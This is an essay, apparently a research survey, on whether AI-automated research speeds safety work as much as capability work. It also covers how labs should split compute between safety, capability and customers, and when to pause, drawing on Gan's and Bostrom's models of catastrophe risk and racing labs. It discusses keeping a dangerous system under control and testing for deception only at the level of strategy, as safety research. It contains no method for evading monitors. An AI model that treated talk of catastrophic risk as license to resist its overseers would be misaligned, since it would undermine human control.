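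Now suppose that capability research goes twice as fast and safety research on its own doesn't speed up, but a quarter of safety progress comes from capability research. The safety speed-up is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25, and the ratio of safety speed-up to capability speed-up is 0.63, compared with 0.5 without the spillover. In both cases the spillover moves the ratio toward 1. The more the two fields overlap, the closer their speed-ups stay, even if the fields differ in feedback or compute.

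A lab that wants c/a well above 1 should therefore prefer safety research that does little to make models more capable. Tests for dangerous capabilities and probes that detect requests for cyberattacks probably qualify, but better ways to train agents to follow complicated instructions obviously make models more capable.

### Which safety areas can keep pace

Safety research is most likely to keep pace with capability research in areas where results can be scored automatically and experiments need little compute. These include training known kinds of bad behavior out of models, building probes, testing for dangerous capabilities, and much of AI control. Anthropic's alignment experiments were of this kind. Theoretical work on questions that are already precisely stated is also among the areas most likely to keep pace, and it could well speed up more than capability research because it doesn't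 have to wait for chips.

It is harder to say whether interpretability research would speed up as much as capability research. Agents can run many small experiments on a model's internal activity, but it is often unclear whether an explanation of that activity is right. Agents can quickly test explanations that predict what the model will do next, but researchers may collect other explanations much faster than they can find out which are right.

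The work least likely to keep pace is deciding what deception or alignment means, judging how far a test result applies to a much stronger system, and combining the evidence into a safety case. Feedback on this work is poor, the work requires insight, and a lab would have to trust the AI that did it. This group also includes Soares's longest chains.

A lab probably needs every kind of safety research before it can show that a system is safe, so slow areas delay it more than the average speed-up suggests. Suppose half of the necessary research becomes ten times as fast and the other half, which has to follow it, doesn't speed up. The average speed-up is 5.5, but by the reasoning of Amdahl's law, the whole project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. If capability advances twice as fast, safety falls behind even though half of the safety research sped up tenfold.

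Better data could replace some of this guesswork. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, say that nobody knows whether AI raises productivity more in safety teams or in other teams. They think safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. They recommend that companies test AI on both kinds of research task and regularly ask staff, such as those in safety and pre-training teams, how much AI helps them. Experiments that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks would be more objective but take much more effort.

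Even good surveys would measure the gain in labor rather than c and a. Safety research could speed up more than capability research despite a smaller gain in labor. Suppose capability researchers reported a ninefold gain and safety researchers a fivefold one. If compute limits the capability speed-up to a factor of two, as in Cotra's calculation, and labor has a share of 0.8 in safety research, c is about 3.6. To compare the two speed-ups directly, researchers would need an index of safety knowledge to set beside the index of capability. Nobody has built one, and no study has measured both speed-ups on a single scale.

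## How much compute to give safety research, and when

Automated researchers run on chips that a lab could use for something else. At current list prices, Finnveden's 15,000 AI researchers would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a month, not counting their experiments. A lab that wants to speed up safety research a lot therefore has to take compute from its customers or from capability research. It also has to decide whether to use that compute now or wait until its AI researchers are better.

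Safety research has received little compute so far. According to company figures cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, it accounted for about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

### Customers or capability research

Gan starts with a lab that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. An extra percentage point for safety supports the same research whether it comes from capability research or from serving customers, but the side effects differ.

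If the lab takes the compute for safety research from customers, they get less service during the takeoff period, and capability advances on its original schedule. Taking it from capability research delays every later milestone. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each milestone, but the lab is also exposed to state risk for longer. Customers lose out in this case too, because better models reach them later.

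In Gan's scenario, moving one point of compute from capability research to safety research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. It lowers the cumulative hazard by 25 percent more than taking the point from customers does, mostly because the delay allows more time for learning. Whether the extra reduction is worth the delay depends on what happens to the lab's compute afterward.

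At the end of the takeoff period, the lab in the model no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its chips. If customers can use all of these chips, their share of compute jumps to 95 percent, so they lose a lot of service for every month that the end of takeoff is delayed. It is then better to take compute for safety research from customers, which reduces hazard by 0.084 per unit of service they lose, than from capability research, which reduces it by 0.062 per unit. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, they lose much less from a delay, and the figure for capability research rises to 0.111. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff period.

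For his main results, Gan lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If this loss is spread evenly, safety research gets a share of 14.8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Taking more of the loss early lowers the chance to 51 percent. If the original risk is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Cutting capability research as well improves on these results by less than one percentage point.

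The best plan Gan found starts by giving safety research more than a third of all compute and returns to the usual 5 percent by about month 15. A simpler plan, with about 26 percent for the first year and 5 percent after that, does nearly as well. Early research protects against more of the danger ahead. Customers also lose less from it early on, when models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips.

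Better AI researchers later in the takeoff period weaken the case for using compute on safety early, but they don't easily reverse it. The lab should raise safety's share relative to customers' at some point only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over that period. If one applies Gan's condition to his full-speed path, even a tenfold rise wouldn't be enough, because the remaining hazard shrinks so quickly.

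His conclusion about where safety compute should come from is much easier to overturn, because it depends on how much compute capability research already uses. The larger that share, the less losing one percentage point of total compute delays capability research. Above a share of 64 percent, capability research is the better source however many chips customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so capability research may have received less than 64 percent. If it received more, safety compute should come from capability research.

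The same conclusion holds if customers sacrifice more, because each further cut hurts them more. If they gave up 69 percent of the value of their services, the best plan that took compute only from customers would leave a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. A plan that also cut capability research would leave a 21 percent chance for the same loss to customers, even if customers could later use every freed chip.

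Automated researchers could strengthen the case for taking safety research's compute from customers instead of from capability research. Slowing capability research is attractive in the model partly because it gives safety research more time, and half of safety learning needs time but no dedicated compute. If AI agents do most of the research, safety learning will probably depend more on chips, which would make an extra chip worth more relative to an extra month.

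### A 20 percent pledge and a 25 percent floor

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for research on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years. It disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024, less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

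The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI already had. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of its current compute will be 5 percent of its total after a year and 2.5 percent after 18 months.

Requiring a minimum share of current compute would avoid this problem. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could set minimum shares for outside customers and for safety research, ideally transparent research. In its example, described by Gan, customers get at least 70 percent and published safety research gets at least 25 percent. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, a tenth of its share in Gan's scenario.

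Most of the effect would come from the cut to capability research. Gan's equations imply that raising safety's share to 25 percent by taking compute from customers, with capability research still at 50 percent, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 46 percent. The full 70–25–5 split would lower it to about 12 percent, but the takeoff period would last 33 months instead of 18. That 15-month delay might be too long, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a foreign rival would need only about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Gan's simulation of the policy therefore gives capability research 7.7 percent, which limits the delay to 12 months.

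These requirements would be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can distinguish training a model from serving it to customers, but an inspector would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. A lab could relabel its projects, or choose safety projects that also make its models more capable. In Gan's tests of fixed shares, this spillover into capabilities was the main reason a regulator would regret a rule chosen in advance.

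### What a month's pause is worth

A lab can also pause capability research to give safety research more time. Gan measures the value of a month's pause, in cumulative hazard avoided, as

mA − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge the lab gains in that month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of waiting with the current model. If m is small, the gain removes about a fraction m of the hazard ahead, or mA. Pausing for the month adds w, because the current model remains dangerous during the pause.

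At the start of the takeoff period, a month of pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Its value then falls because the current model becomes more dangerous and there is less hazard left to reduce. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good. If the lab moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

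AI researchers could make a late pause much more valuable by raising m. At month 17 of Gan's full-speed path, A is about 0.66 and w about 0.18. At the usual learning rate, a month's pause would remove 0.06 of hazard and add 0.18. If AI researchers made learning at least 3.2 times as fast during the pause, its first days would reduce the total hazard. At 5.3 times the usual speed, those days would be worth as much as an ordinary pause at the very start.

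Gan also compares starting dates for a 12-month pause, during which the lab moves its capability compute into safety research before resuming its original path. In some cases, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, or the lab loses half of its initial knowledge by then because that knowledge doesn't apply to stronger models. In every case, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent.

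| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

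Starting at once is best or tied for best, unless research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades, both together. Even then, waiting nine months improves the result by only about three points. A lab that doesn't know which case it is in would lose little by starting early.

A limit on monthly risk can change the best date to start a pause. In the last case in the table, a limit of 0.15 a month would allow a pause to start only between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause wouldn't produce enough lasting knowledge to keep the final models under the limit, and a later one would start after the lab had exceeded it. The best permitted pause starts at month 13.5 and lowers the risk by 43.2 points.

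A lab gives up less by pausing early than it might seem, because its compute keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, a lab that waits a year has four times as many chips, so it can repeat its original capability path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent and use the rest for safety research and customers. In one version, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for 7.5 months, then uses 21 percent for capability research, 40 percent for safety research and 39 percent for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose about 4 percent of the value of their services over five years, but about half of the value over the first two years.

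### The case for a short pause after AGI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a case for pausing later, when AGI exists but is not yet in wide use. Before then, he expects moderate progress, because safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

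He divides the time after AGI into four phases. The table uses the first of his eight scenarios, in which AGI is available immediately. The last column comes from applying the simplest version of his model to each phase.

| Phase after AGI exists | Length | Reduction in risk per year | Reduction over the phase | Risk above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 30% | 2% |
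| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 23% | 32% |
| Very slow progress | Unlimited | 2% | No fixed total | 54% |

In that version, waiting increases the expected remaining life of people alive today as long as the risk of launching the system is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The death rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research lowers the launch risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 per year and, assuming superintelligence would cure aging, m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If research lowers the risk faster, people should wait for a lower risk before launching.

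If the launch risk is 50 percent when AGI arrives, it falls to about 35 percent after 0.3 years and 26 percent after 1.3 years. Waiting into the next phase would be justified only if the risk were above 32 percent, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years. The best pause is the same in Bostrom's fuller model, which adds discounting, a better quality of life after AGI and aversion to risk. It is 0.3 years if the initial risk is 5 percent and 6.3 years if the initial risk is 80 percent.

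Those first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. At 5 percent a year, a rate Bostrom uses for research before AGI in some scenarios, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. Measured by how fast the logarithm of the risk falls, safety research progresses about 23 times as fast in the first phase as it would at the 5 percent rate, and 5.6 times as fast in the second. These rates are assumptions, but the argument holds as long as safety progress is much faster at first and soon slows.

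The burst also gives people in the model a reason to reach AGI sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a case where AGI would normally arrive in five years, the initial risk is 50 percent, and safety research before AGI lowers the risk by 5 percent a year. The best launch date is then 3.7 years before AGI would normally arrive, so the lab would reach AGI as fast as it could and pause for 1.3 years before launching. But the model assumes that the burst is just as large after a rush. If researchers need years of preparation to make good use of the new system, rushing would lose some of the benefit.

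Bostrom's objective also differs from Gan's. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and on his assumptions a successful launch would prevent most later deaths, so the longer the delay, the more people die before a launch could save them. Launching at once would raise the average life expectancy of people alive today even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97 percent. Gan minimizes the chance of catastrophe within limits on delay and lost services, and doesn't count deaths from aging or disease. Someone who also cared about future generations would usually accept much longer delays than Bostrom's model favors.

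The best pause depends heavily on the objective. Suppose that AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 80 percent and safety research before AGI lowers it by 5 percent a year. In a version where deaths from other causes almost stop before launch, the best pause rises from 2.2 years to 22.2 years if people also discount the future at half the usual rate.

Bostrom and Gan also disagree about the danger of waiting. In Bostrom's model, the AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so studying it first adds no risk. In Gan's scenario, the final model still has a state risk of about 0.6 a month after all the lab's research. At that rate, and without further safety progress, the chance of catastrophe during a 3.6-month pause would be 88 percent. A late pause is therefore a good idea only if the lab can keep its most capable system under control while studying it. Bostrom says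 his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

### How rivals shorten the pause

A pause may last only as long as a lab's lead. Bostrom thinks a leading lab that spends its lead on a pause is relatively unlikely to cause the problems of a government ban, but he puts current leads at a few months. That might be enough for his 3.6-month pause but not for one of 1.3 years. Finnveden's calculation assumed a lead of this kind, and speeding up safety research would let the lab do more of it in that time.

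Competition also speeds up everything before the pause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing labs take 18 months to get through the takeoff period, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. Each lab gains a commercial advantage by arriving first, while the others bear part of the extra danger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly concludes that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry uses more of it for speed and less for safety.

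Requiring every lab to do more safety research would solve only part of this problem. In Gan's racing model, where labs choose their own speed, a compulsory safety share of 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under the common rule on capability research, the chance is 4.1 percent. Six leading AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model.

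### Early work that later researchers can use

If automated researchers will soon be much faster, some work done today will save little time, because they could quickly redo it. Work that makes them faster or more reliable is worth more. Raising c by 1 throughout an 18-month takeoff adds as much safety knowledge as 18 months of research at the original speed.

Chen and colleagues' agents relied on benchmarks that people had already chosen, and a single benchmark was not enough to guide them. A lab with a varied set of tests for deception, some hidden from its agents, could use faster researchers immediately.

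Precisely stated problems should keep their value too. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture took people ten years to formulate and an AI system less than three days to prove. If Africa is right that AI speeds up formalization much less than proof, people should work on definitions now and leave many proofs until later. They should also start now on Soares's long conceptual chains, because a late speed-up might not shorten them enough.

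Better ways of checking results would make all later research more useful. Suppose AI researchers build up an apparent knowledge stock of 4, but a quarter of their results are wrong. Cutting the error rate to 10 percent would raise the real stock from 3 to 3.6, which is worth about seven months of safety research at Gan's original rate.

Tests of a finished system can also improve the decision to launch it. Bostrom models a series of imperfect safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and earlier research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, the tests reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent, mostly by leading people to wait longer. In another scenario, they shorten the average wait by two years and slightly raise the risk. The benefit depends on people being willing to change their plans when a system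 fails.

Regulators would benefit from better measurements of how much safety research reduces risk. Gan considers a regulator who wants to promise both a monthly risk limit of 0.0492 and a delay of no more than a year. If safety research might be less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy can guarantee both. A regulator who could rule out anything below 69 percent could keep both promises, but customers would lose 13 percent of services over five years. Ruling out anything below 100 percent would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent.

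Agreements to pause may need the earliest start. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop capability research while their compute keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either country could catch up or pull ahead by secretly resuming research, and the less time the other would have to respond. In the paper's example, the country that is behind could catch up in 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, but in only 5.7 months if it resumed after two years.

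Both countries can afford enough monitoring to prevent this for 18.9 months. If they also commit to matching amounts of safety research and can verify them, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. These numbers depend on assumed benefits and costs for each country. Even the longest period is just over half the length of the five-year pause in one of the AI Futures Project's plans.

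According to the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Bostrom warns that pausing too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Governments can reduce that risk by working now on ways to count chips and audit data centers, without yet stopping any research.
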